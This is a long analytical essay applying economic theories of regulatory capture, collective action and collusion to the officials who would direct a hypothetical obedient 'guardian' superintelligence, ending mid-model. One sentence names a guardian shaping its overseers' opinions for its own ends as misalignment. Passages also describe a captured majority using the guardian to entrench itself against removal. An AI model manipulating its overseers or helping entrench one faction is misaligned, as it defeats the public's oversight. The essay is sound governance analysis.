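# Regulatory Capture and the Officials Who Would Oversee a Guardian AI

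## What it would mean to capture a guardian AI's overseers

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence, far more capable than any human at every kind of intellectual work, whose job is to protect humanity from catastrophe. The usual reason for wanting one is that technology keeps making mass destruction easier. If a handful of people could one day release an engineered virus or a swarm of armed drones, police and treaties might be too slow to stop them, and perhaps only a machine that watches the whole world could step in early enough. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed an early version, a system somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

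Goertzel's nanny would run on goals that its builders had programmed in advance, with a strong inhibition against changing them. A guardian AI instead takes direction from human officials, its overseers, who set its priorities and grant exemptions from its restrictions. To people who feared that the nanny would become a dictator, Goertzel replied that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology and not about intelligent systems in general. That reply does not address the same fear about a guardian AI, because humans control it.

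We assume throughout that the guardian is aligned and obedient, meaning that it tries to do what its overseers want and does not deceive them. This is a strong assumption, but it isolates the overseers as the weak point. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI aligned with people's goals will work towards bad outcomes if those goals are thoughtless or malicious, and that whoever controls a powerful enough system could take control of humanity. They mostly have in mind controllers with ambitions of their own. But outsiders could capture even decent overseers who have no wish to rule anybody, by steering them, one decision after another, towards whatever suits the outsiders.

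### What the overseers would decide

Somebody has to tell even a perfectly obedient guardian what to guard against. At a minimum the overseers would settle the following.

- Which dangers count. An engineered pandemic surely would. Mass unemployment, or a slow loss of political freedom, is open to argument.
- Which research and which weapons the guardian bans, and where exactly the line runs, for instance how much computing power a firm may use to train a new AI.
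- Who is exempt. A vaccine laboratory may need to handle a virus that nobody else may touch.
- What the public learns about threats, bans and exemptions. Some of it would have to stay secret, because a full account of a new weapon can serve as a recipe.
- Who succeeds them, and by what procedure.

Each of these decisions would be worth a great deal to somebody. But nobody seems to have applied the theory of regulatory capture directly to such a body. The theory was developed around agencies such as railway commissions and airline regulators, and extending it to a guardian is largely inference.

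### What counts as capture

People accuse agencies of capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the economic models and data and found little evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to define the term more strictly. They say capture has occurred when regulation repeatedly or consistently moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, because of that industry's own intent and action. They use "industry" as shorthand and accept that a labour union or an activist movement can also capture a rule. Their definition covers both the law and how officials apply it, which for a guardian AI means its founding charter and the day-to-day directions it receives.

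Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. Suppose a group of drug companies wants an exemption from a ban on making viruses more contagious. The accuser must first give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, such as that the overseers should exempt research only if it can be expected to save more lives than it endangers. Second, the accuser must show that policy has shifted, with the overseers beginning to approve projects that fail this standard and profit the companies. Third, the accuser must show that the companies set out to get those approvals and that their efforts plausibly caused a good part of the change. It isn't enough to show that the companies had a motive or that they benefited. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry can gain from coincidence, from mistakes, from an agency's gradual drift, or as a by-product of rules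 that serve the public well.

This standard is high, possibly too high. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. The editors name the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, as the case closest to meeting their standard, and even there they find capture hard to prove. The public interest would be even harder to identify with a guardian, because its overseers would have to weigh small chances of enormous disasters against ordinary benefits such as new medicines, and reasonable people disagree widely about that tradeoff. Dropping the requirement would still be a mistake. Wallach also observes that a charge of capture lets the accuser avoid showing why a policy is bad, and a guardian's overseers would constantly face that charge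 from everyone they had turned down.

### Bribes, coups, lobbying, mistakes and manipulation

Capture and bribery can each occur without the other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, notes that capture need not involve corruption. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter think that unspoken deals over campaign money or later jobs are far more typical in the United States than outright bribes. Some officials of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, did take bribes and excessive gifts from the industry. Yet Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach recounts, found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production, the policy that critics attributed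 to capture. Likewise, an overseer who took a drone maker's money for an exemption that the other overseers already favoured on good grounds would commit a crime without changing policy.

In a coup, somebody takes the guardian from its lawful overseers, or the overseers turn it on everyone else. Capture leaves the same offices and procedures in place, but it can become a coup. Suppose a bloc of states gets its candidate into every vacancy for fifteen years, always by the rules, until it holds a majority. If decisions have favored the bloc at the public's expense, the overseers have been captured. This becomes a coup if the majority then directs the guardian to stop anyone from ever removing that majority.

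Open lobbying is harder to distinguish from capture, and it is often useful, because the people who run a laboratory know things about it that officials do not. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, call industry participation an important part of policymaking but warn that it can cause capture. Suppose an association of AI developers publishes a technical case that some limit is too strict, and the overseers relax it. The data would not show whether the association had captured the overseers or fairly persuaded them, a problem Wallach notes in one study of US transport rules. The difference would be whether the new limit is worse for the public, which is the point in dispute. Carpenter and Moss also write that, for capture, the industry must push policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". Taken strictly, this excludes any group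 that believes its own case, as many lobbyists probably do. It seems more workable to ask whether the group deliberately sought the decision, regardless of its sincerity.

Officials can also make mistakes without outside influence. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. The refusal spared existing stations some competition and became a classic example of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and, as Moss and Carpenter report, found almost no evidence for the charge. There was no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Whether the decision was right is a separate question. A guardian's overseers could similarly ban a branch of biology on poor evidence and thereby protect firms from rivals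 to their older products. This would be a mistake rather than capture unless those firms had worked to bring about the ban.

Finally, capture differs from manipulation by the guardian. A guardian that shaped its overseers' opinions for its own ends would be misaligned, which the starting assumption rules out. But an obedient guardian could still serve a captured overseer. For example, one of nine overseers, already close to a weapons manufacturer, might order the guardian to write the most persuasive briefing it can for the other eight. This would count as capture because the persuasion, even if superhuman, would serve the manufacturer's purpose.

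### Who is the regulator and who is the regulated

The overseers and the guardian together are the regulator, and the regulated parties are all those whose dangerous activities the guardian restricts. Although the overseers supervise the guardian, it is not a regulated party like an AI company under an ordinary regulator, because an obedient guardian has no business of its own to protect and nothing to lobby for.

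| | Ordinary agency | Guardian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Legislators and agency heads | The authors of the guardian's charter, then the overseers |
| Who enforces them | Inspectors, lawyers and courts | The guardian |
| Who has to comply | Firms in one industry or line of activity | States, armies, laboratories, AI developers and anyone else under a restriction |
| What an interest group might want | A licence, a looser standard, a barrier against rivals | An exemption, a narrower ban, a ban on somebody else |

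The analogy with ordinary regulatory capture is probably weakest for enforcement. The captured head of an ordinary agency still depends on inspectors, who may stall or talk to a newspaper, whereas an obedient guardian AI would apply a bad exemption as faithfully as a good one.

Many groups beyond those under a restriction would also have reason to seek influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway a central AI regulator. According to the same paper, technology firms have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for barriers against their competitors, so the regulated firms may not be the main worry. A medical association, for example, could press the overseers to classify automated diagnosis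 as a danger to humanity. Pressure can also come from people who favor caution, such as the activists Carpenter and Moss mention, who value safety or the environment more than the general public does.

### Weak and strong capture

Capture comes in degrees, and a captured regulator may still be worth having. Moss and Carpenter express this with a simple formula. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost, and C the loss from capture, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. Let η be the least net benefit at which the regulation is preferable to the alternative. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if B − K − C is below η, and weak otherwise.

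Suppose B = 100, K = 40 and η = 0. Without capture, the regulation yields a net benefit of 60. If capture causes a loss of 30, the net benefit falls to 30. The public is then worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation, so the capture is weak. If the loss is 70, the net benefit is −10 and the public would be better off with no regulation, so the capture is strong. The dividing line between weak and strong capture is C = B − K − η, which is 60 in this example.

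Whether capture is strong doesn't depend only on how far an interest group bends decisions. If B were only 45 and the cost were still 40, a loss of 10 would already be strong capture, even though the group had changed very little. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

This comfort may not extend to a guardian. If the guardian prevents the end of civilisation, B is immense, and the overseers could hand out many favours before the public would be better off without it. But C could be immense too. A single exemption for a laboratory that then lets a lethal virus escape could wipe out all of B, so a group that hardly ever got its way might still produce strong capture. The cutoff for strong capture also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a less drastic arrangement, such as a treaty with inspections, would yield a net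 benefit of 40. Then η is 40, the dividing line in the example drops from 60 to 20, and the loss of 30 that counted as weak capture now counts as strong. All of this assumes that the public could still switch to the alternative, which a guardian might not allow.

### Loosening the rules and shutting out rivals

The early theorists mainly thought of capture as something industries seek. George Stigler, the economist most closely associated with the idea, held that industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, typically to keep competitors out. Such cases still occur. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, which Wallach finds easy to read as a wish for rules that would be hard on upstart competitors.

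In corrosive capture, by contrast, the interest group gets officials to loosen a restriction, remove it or leave it unenforced. Carpenter and Moss's plausible examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the other kind. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the word "capture" no longer fits, because firms today mostly want to weaken their regulators rather than take them over. Carpenter and Moss agree with him about the facts but keep the word, under their broader definition.

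The broader definition seems right for a guardian, because the guardian exists to prevent outcomes like a loosened ban on engineered viruses. The distinction also affects the remedy. Abolishing a regulation may help when an industry has used it to keep out rivals, but Carpenter and Moss note that strong corrosive capture may instead call for replacing the whole framework with one that actually constrains the firms.

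Exemptions from a guardian's rules would often do both kinds of damage at once. If the overseers ban a line of AI research and then exempt one company, they weaken the protection against that research and give the company a monopoly that the guardian will enforce.

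## Who would seek influence, and why small groups often win

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) bases its account of capture on the state's unique power to coerce. A state can tax people and tell firms and households what to do without their consent, so an industry that manages to direct this power can use it to raise profits. Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply.

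Stigler was writing about oil refiners, truckers and barbers. But a guardian AI would probably hold more power to coerce than any state ever has, and its overseers would decide how to direct that power. If Stigler is even roughly right, a great many groups would want to influence those decisions.

### What a group could get

Stigler thought industries mainly want four things from a state. Each has a plausible counterpart among the decisions a guardian's overseers would make, though these counterparts are inferred and not part of his theory.

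- A subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, even if they carried no mail. The overseers may have no treasury, but they could direct the guardian to design a vaccine and give the design to a single manufacturer.
- Control over new competitors. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely. The overseers could ban a class of experiment but exempt every laboratory that already does it, so that the ban falls only on rivals.
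- Control over substitutes and complements, meaning products that replace the industry's own or that people use alongside it. Butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Similarly, a maker of conventional vaccines might want a ban on the engineered microbes that could replace them, and looser rules for the laboratories that supply its ingredients.
- Fixed prices. Firms that have shut out newcomers may still undercut one another, and they may want an authority that can stop it. If the overseers capped the computing power that AI developers could sell and divided the cap into quotas, the developers would have a cartel with the guardian as its enforcer.

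Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and to prefer this to cash. Suppose a fund pays $100 million a year to five laboratories, or $20 million each. If fifteen more laboratories open, each gets only $5 million. A ban on new laboratories would prevent this. Stigler used this reasoning to explain why oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, while $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well.

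Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, pointed out a gap in this explanation, which is that the government could restrict the cash to firms that existed on a certain date. That seems right, so the preference for quotas needs a further reason. Posner suspected that public-interest language survives in politics because it makes it harder for people to find out what a policy does to them. A quota that supposedly protects national defence is easier to justify than a cash payment. If so, a guardian would be a convenient source of favours, because every ban it enforces can already be presented as preventing catastrophe.

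Some industries have little use for a state's help. Stigler noted that nobody could easily restrict the supply of domestic servants, or stop people from sharing their cars instead of taking the bus. These are mostly problems of enforcement, and a machine that watches the whole world wouldn't have them. A charter that confined the guardian to preventing catastrophes would rule out most requests for this kind of help, but an industry's obvious response would be to argue that its competitors are a catastrophic danger.

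The table lists groups that would have the most to gain, with a rough guess at how easily each could act together.

| Group | What it could gain | How easily it could organise |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | Limits on computing power that bind smaller rivals | Easily, as a handful of firms |
| Drug and biotechnology companies | Permission to work with banned microbes | Easily for the largest firms |
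| Arms makers | A narrow definition of a banned weapon | Easily, with governments as customers |
| Powerful states | Exemptions for their own arsenals and bans on others' | Each can act alone |
| Suppliers of the guardian's chips, power and sensors | Wider surveillance and more equipment | Easily, if there are few of them |
| Professions such as medicine and law | A ruling that automated competitors are dangerous | Fairly easily, through existing associations |
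| Movements for or against a technology | A ban stricter or looser than most people want | Depends on conviction more than profit |
| Everyone who bears the risk | Fewer dangerous exemptions | With great difficulty |
| Future people | Fewer dangerous exemptions | Not at all |

The suppliers would owe their business to the guardian. In a passage on the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Sam Peltzman describes a similar situation, which he calls "reverse capture", where a regulator creates the industry, as has happened with biofuels.

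### Five firms against eight billion people

Most of the people in the table are in its last two rows, but they often don't win. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why. Olson argued that, contrary to what social scientists had tended to assume, people in a large group will not necessarily act on a common interest as a single person would, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. If the group succeeds, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, and one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to whether it succeeds. So a self-interested member keeps the money and hopes that others will pay.

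A small group can avoid this problem. One member may gain enough to make paying the whole cost worthwhile, or the members may be few enough to notice when somebody stops contributing. Even then, Olson expected small groups to do less than would be best for them, with the largest members paying an unfair share of the cost.

Suppose five firms want an exemption to work with a dangerous virus. The exemption would bring them $10 billion, or $2 billion each, but it would also expose each of the world's eight billion people to an extra one-in-a-million chance of death. If each person would pay $5 to avoid this risk, the public's loss is $40 billion, four times the firms' gain, so the overseers ought to refuse.

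Suppose that a $100 million campaign of studies, lobbyists and conferences would raise the chance of the exemption by ten percentage points. That increase would be worth $200 million to each of the five firms, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the entire campaign. An equally effective campaign against the exemption would be worth 50 cents to each member of the public and cost each of them 1.25 cents. The public as a whole would get back 40 times what it spent, compared with ten times for the five firms. But no one person's 1.25 cents would change the outcome, and just finding out that the exemption was under discussion would take time worth more than 50 cents.

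Voting does not solve the problem. Stigler emphasised that citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, so they cannot use a vote to express a view about one import quota. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten enemies who will work to elect a more agreeable successor, while the people who benefit from the refusals barely notice them. As Stigler put it, nobody can stay in office on the combined support of those who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies, unnecessary navy shipyards and so on.

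This part of the theory carries over less well, however, because Stigler's seller is a political party, which needs votes and money, and the overseers might never stand for election. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, criticise him for hardly distinguishing legislators from bureaucrats, whose incentives differ. The arithmetic above shows who would push hardest, but not what they could offer an appointed official. If elected governments chose the overseers, though, the five firms could try to influence those governments, and Stigler's account would apply more directly.

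Some large groups do have powerful lobbies. Olson explained these lobbies as by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons. A union may be able to make membership compulsory, and a professional association may offer its members services they cannot get elsewhere. The organisation can then spend part of the dues on politics. This would give a medical association a large advantage in lobbying a guardian's overseers, because it already has members, money and staff. The people who would die in a pandemic have no shared reason to join an organisation that could lobby for them.

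Future people are even less able to defend their interests than the consumers and taxpayers who, Olson thought, suffered in silence. Consumers and taxpayers could in principle organise if somebody offered them a strong enough reason to join, but people who don't exist yet cannot join, pay, vote, protest or read the overseers' decisions. If a catastrophe would prevent many future generations from living, most of those with something at stake are absent. Only living people could lobby for them, and Olson admitted that his theory gives little insight into groups that lobby on somebody else's behalf.

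### Stigler's test on trucks

Stigler also tried to show that organised interests explain actual rules. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take business from the railroads. Some of these limits blatantly favoured the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

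To look for a general pattern, Stigler fitted an equation to the states' limits:

weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (good roads)

"Farm trucks" is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers. Stigler expected states with many farm trucks to permit heavier loads, because farmers were politically powerful. The second variable is the average distance that railroads carried freight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less reason to fight them. The last variable is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface, which stands for the public's interest in protecting its roads.

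All three coefficients were positive, as he predicted. Across 48 states, the variables accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits on four-wheel trucks (R² = 0.502). An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, with data from 46 states, the variables accounted for about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.243). Stigler described all three variables as statistically significant, but the t-value for road quality in the six-wheel equation is 1.15, below the usual threshold of about 2.

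The main difficulty is that the same pattern could arise without capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on work by Daniel Carpenter, suggest that sparsely populated states might have both longer rail hauls, because goods have to travel further, and higher weight limits, because a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A regulator who cared only about the public could then have produced Stigler's correlation. The equation also doesn't measure what the railroads did, so it cannot show that the industry's own efforts caused the shift, as Carpenter and Moss require. And since road quality helps to predict the limits on four-wheel trucks, the results fit a mixture of public and private motives at least as well as they fit railroad control. The station rules in Texas and Louisiana seem to be better evidence than the regression.

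Stigler's second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, which he called "not robust". Over half of the coefficients were not significant. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, who were livestock farmers. States with relatively many livestock licensed veterinarians later, which suggests that organised opponents may be able to delay a rule that scattered customers would let through.

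### Why no group gets everything

Stigler sometimes wrote as if the industry simply wins. Peltzman turned the theory into a model in 1976 and got a less extreme result. In his model an official sets a price p, which gives the industry a profit π, and wants as much political support M as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and the industry gives more as its profit rises. The official therefore maximises M(p, π), where profit depends on price through a function π = f(p). At the best price for the official,

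M_π = −M_p / f_p

where each subscript means the effect of a small increase in that variable. On the left is the support the official gains from one more dollar of industry profit. On the right is the support the official would gain from a price cut that costs the industry one dollar. If the two sides differed, the official could gain support by moving the price.

The official therefore sets the price below the level that maximises the industry's profit, because a tiny cut from that level costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. Consumers usually don't get the lowest possible price either, because a small increase from there wins more support from the industry than it loses among consumers.

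The same reasoning can apply to an exemption. Let x be its breadth, from 0 for no exemption to 10 for everything the firms want. Suppose the overseers gain 20x − x² in support from the firms and lose 8x to public opposition. Their net support, 12x − x², is highest at x = 6. If a newspaper investigation doubled the loss to 16x, the best choice for the overseers would fall to x = 2. If the public noticed nothing, it would be x = 10.

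The result depends on the opposition people express, which could be far smaller than the harm they face. This matters a great deal for a guardian AI, because the risks would be technical and some of the facts secret. A compromise is also less reassuring here than with prices, because a single narrow exemption can be enough for strong capture.

Rival groups might restrain each other, as when one AI developer objects to another's exemption, but they could also make a deal at everyone else's expense. Posner argued that much regulation may come from coalitions between an industry and its organised customers, in which the industry gets monopoly profits, the customers get better service or lower prices, and unorganised consumers pay. Two hostile states could similarly agree to support each other's requests for exemptions.

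### When large groups win

Posner generally preferred Stigler's theory to its competitors, but he thought it was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". The theory can explain a win by either a small group or a large one, since small groups are easy to organise and large ones have votes. With few firms and many employees, the car industry should have been formidable, yet it failed to stop new safety and emissions rules. Posner also complained that researchers had picked cases that seemed, from a distance, to favour the theory. He knew of only three studies that truly tested it, and only the one on trucks clearly supported it.

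He also questioned whether large groups are at such a disadvantage. If 10,000 firms give a dollar each, they raise as much as ten firms that give $1,000 each. In the virus example, if one person in a thousand gave $12.50, together they would match the firms' $100 million campaign. Olson would reply that a rational, self-interested person would not give even that. But plenty of people do give to causes, so Olson's theory seems to have a real weakness when applied to matters of life and death.

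Later events fit poorly with the stronger version of Stigler's claim. Coglianese, in ProMarket, notes that within about a decade of Stigler's paper, the United States dismantled much of its control over prices and entry in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. In the 1970s the country also adopted extensive environmental and consumer regulation, which industries opposed and the theory does not obviously explain.

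Peltzman saw part of this change firsthand, as he describes in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that wanted more competition in freight transport. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against reform. The railroads and the firms that shipped goods stood to gain from it but did not actively lobby for it. The plan failed after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most members of Congress had some truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

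Truckers and Teamsters were not a small group, so their early success suggests that organisation matters more than size. Peltzman attributes their later defeat to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions of dollars the government was paying to cover a bankrupt railroad's losses. He concludes that industries often resist new regulation and sometimes fail to stop it, but usually have a prominent role in running it once it exists. If AI companies fought the creation of a guardian and lost, we could therefore infer little about their influence over it ten years later.

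*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012) challenges Olson most directly, arguing that diffuse interests quite often win. Its case studies cover consumer policy, retail, credit, pharmaceuticals and agriculture in several countries. Trumbull argues that the hard part is gaining legitimacy. He finds that activists, regulators and some firms form alliances around a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm, and he credits these alliances with limiting industry's power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

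A review by Rauch, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day*, gives several reasons why diffuse groups can win. The public trusts weak groups more because they seem less selfish. Ideology can motivate people as well as money. Diffuse groups can ally themselves with concentrated ones, as when consumers join exporters to oppose trade barriers. And officials sometimes take up the cause of people who have not organised. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, started a federal pension programme before retired people thought of themselves as a political group.

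This evidence counts against the idea that small groups always win, but Olson claimed only that large groups need something besides their common interest. He accepted that religious and philanthropic lobbies fit his theory badly. In a footnote on utopian movements, he even allowed that a person could reasonably make a real sacrifice to slightly raise the probability of a nearly infinite benefit. People who believe that an exemption could end humanity might reason this way, and so might people who believe that a banned technology would bring paradise. Both groups could become serious lobbies, despite having thousands or millions of members.

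Trumbull's alliances would probably form most easily around dangers that people can picture, such as a laboratory near a city or a weapon that has already killed somebody. The freight reformers could point to inflation and a bankrupt railroad. Opponents of an exemption that adds a one-in-a-million risk have nothing to point to unless the disaster occurs, and by then it may be too late to organise. Rauch's example of Roosevelt offers some hope for future people, since living officials can act for those who have no lobby. But the living would also enjoy the cheaper medicines and faster progress that a risky exemption brings, so even officials who sincerely represent future people would have a reason to side with the five firms.

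## How discretion becomes something an official can trade

Overseers who never stand for election would have little use for votes or campaign money, but the five firms in the virus example could offer them other things. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) list bribes and the hope of a later job with a regulated firm or its lawyers. Like Moss and Carpenter, they think bribes are the less common of the two. Officials may also value their friendships with people in the industry. An industry can also refrain from criticising an agency in public, or help elected politicians who have influence over the agency.

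An official needs something to offer in exchange, and in the models below it is silence. The official learns something the government doesn't know and can keep it quiet without anyone finding out. Officials with more discretion over what they report have more to trade.

### An official who knows more than the government

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985, published as an article in 1986) argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both the effort that goes into supervision and the information that reaches the top. In his model, a principal wants something done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf, but the supervisor and the agent may collude.

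Laffont and Tirole applied this to regulation, with Congress as the principal, an agency as the supervisor and a monopoly as the agent. The monopoly's costs may be naturally low or high, and Congress can't tell which. Congress reimburses the costs and pays the managers extra for the effort of reducing them. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost one, meet an easy target with little effort and keep the pay for effort it didn't make. It would lose that extra pay if Congress knew its true costs.

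Sometimes the agency finds proof of the firm's true costs. It cannot forge such proof, but it can hide it and tell Congress that the search turned up nothing. Let s₁ be the agency's income if it reports that the firm has low costs, s₀ its income if it reports finding nothing, and R the firm's stake. Some value gets lost on the way from the firm to the agency, because a bribe risks prosecution and an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than it costs. Suppose that a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + k dollars. The agency will report truthfully if

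(1 + k)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ R

The left side is what the firm would have to spend to compensate the agency for the reward it gives up by staying quiet, and the right side is the most the firm would be willing to spend.

Suppose a drug company gains $90 million if an official stays silent about a danger, and each dollar of benefit to the official costs the company $1.50. The company can offer the official up to $60 million in benefits, so the reward for speaking up must be at least $60 million to match that offer. If stricter policing raised the company's cost to $3 per dollar of benefit, a $30 million reward would be enough. Halving the company's gain would have the same effect.

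With a guardian AI, the overseers would take the supervisor's role, although the guardian would do most of the investigating. An obedient guardian would keep its findings secret if the overseers told it to. Laffont and Tirole assume a Congress that can reward or punish the agency and that serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. The bigger difference is that the overseers might have nobody above them. Then nobody could pay them for honesty, so s₁ − s₀ would be zero, and any group with a stake could offer them more.

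### Smaller stakes and cruder rules

Laffont and Tirole find that Congress will also try to reduce what a low-cost firm can gain by passing as a high-cost one, because rewards for honesty cost the public money. Suppose that an effort of e costs a firm's managers e²/2, and that a low-cost firm can meet any target with two units less effort than a high-cost firm. If Congress wants an effort of 10 from a high-cost firm, it must pay the managers 50. A low-cost firm passing as high-cost needs an effort of only 8, which costs its managers 32, so they keep 18. If Congress asks for an effort of 6 instead, it pays 18. The low-cost firm then needs an effort of only 4, which costs its managers 8, so their gain falls to 10.

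The smaller stake makes it cheaper to keep the agency honest. But Congress has moved towards a contract that reimburses whatever the firm spends, so a firm whose costs really are high does less to reduce them. It then produces less and charges more.

Nobody pays a bribe in this solution, but the possibility of capture still makes the rules cruder and leaves the low-cost firm with less profit than if it could not influence the agency. Laffont and Tirole suggest that visible attempts at capture are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that most of the effect lies in the rules organisations adopt to prevent them. If so, a lack of scandals around a guardian's overseers would be weak evidence that capture was not harming the public.

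In the extreme case, Congress refuses to let a high-cost firm operate. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, so it has no reason to pay for silence, but the public loses what a high-cost firm would have produced. A guardian's charter could similarly forbid exemptions for work on dangerous viruses. Nobody could then buy an exemption, but vaccine laboratories with good reason to handle those viruses would have to stop.

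### Groups that gain from ignorance

Stigler's theory suggests that influence goes to whichever group is willing and able to pay the most for it. Laffont and Tirole add that a group has more power if it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation by a Congress that knows much less than the industry does. An agency can sell its silence to such a group, but it can't sell the truth to people who want Congress to hear it, because it would report the truth anyway to collect its reward.

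Their example is a group of people who live near a polluting factory. If the pollution comes from production itself, the residents want the factory to produce less. A Congress that is unsure about costs will order less from a high-cost factory than a well-informed Congress would, so the residents would pay the agency to hide what it knows. If output is fixed and the question is how much cleaning equipment to install, a well-informed Congress would order more equipment than an unsure one, so the residents want the agency to report what it knows. They have no reason to pay for silence, and so they lack the power they had over output.

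Opposing groups don't necessarily cancel each other out, either. In the first version of the example, both the factory and the residents benefit from Congress's ignorance. As long as Congress needs the factory, the factory's profits rise when the residents are better organised.

By Olson's argument, the eight billion people who would bear the risk of an exemption would struggle to organise. Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that organising wouldn't help them much anyway, because they want the truth to come out and the principal already pays a reward for it. If no principal does, a well-organised public could pay the reward itself.

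Firms would have reasons to buy overseers' silence, either to prevent a ban or to keep one in place. A laboratory that wants to run a dangerous experiment gains if the overseers hide evidence of the danger, and the maker of an older product gains if they hide evidence that a banned competing product is safe.

An overseer could also extort people by threatening to hide the truth they need unless they pay. Laffont and Tirole mostly dismiss this, because an agency that carried out the threat would lose its reward. But they concede that a supervisor who monitors many subordinates might build a reputation for toughness. A guardian's overseers would decide many cases over the years, so the threat seems more believable from them.

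### Promises that no court will enforce

Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm and the agency can make a binding deal. In practice, an official who hid a danger in return for a job could hardly sue if the firm never hired them. Once the firm has its exemption, it has little reason to keep its promise. The official should expect this and refuse the deal, unless something else makes the promise credible.

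An official may be able to trade discretion because the official and the interest group expect to deal with each other again. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. In the model, the long-run outcome depends on how much the government, the regulator and the firm care about the future, and on what each knows.

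Martimort used the model to explain why regulation becomes less efficient as agencies age. As *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes it, the government commits in advance to a sequence of output levels for the firm, and these levels move further from the efficient ones over time.

The government gets more out of late restrictions than early ones, probably because the firm keeps its promises only to get favours later. Shrinking the stakes in year ten would make the firm's promises less credible in that year and in the nine years before it, because the firm would have less to look forward to. Shrinking the stakes in year one would help only in year one.

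In this account, the old agency works badly because the government has limited its discretion to stop it from selling favours, and its officials need not be lazy or corrupt. A guardian meant to last for centuries might decline in the same way, with overseers who can use their judgment in the first decade but must follow rigid rules by the fifth.

Martimort assumes, however, that the same regulator and firm deal with each other repeatedly. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in an earlier version of *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why short terms of office may not solve the problem, even if an overseer who is about to leave has no more favours to sell.

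### Hiring in public

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, one firm and one government deal with each other indefinitely, while the agency's experts come and go.

1. The firm has a new product, which is worth G to it. With probability q the product is unsafe and would do damage D to other people.
2. An expert at the agency examines the product. If it is unsafe, the expert finds proof. If it is safe, the expert finds nothing.
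3. The expert reports to the government. The expert cannot forge proof of danger but can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost of c, which might include trouble, risk and a bad conscience. With probability η the evidence is impossible to hide.
4. The government approves the product unless the expert has reported a danger.
5. The expert leaves the agency, and the firm may offer a job. Other people can see whether it does and roughly what the job pays.

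The firm would want to hire these experts anyway, because they know the industry. To capture the agency, it pays more than the market wage to every expert who reported no dangers. If it ever fails to pay the extra, later experts stop hiding dangers.

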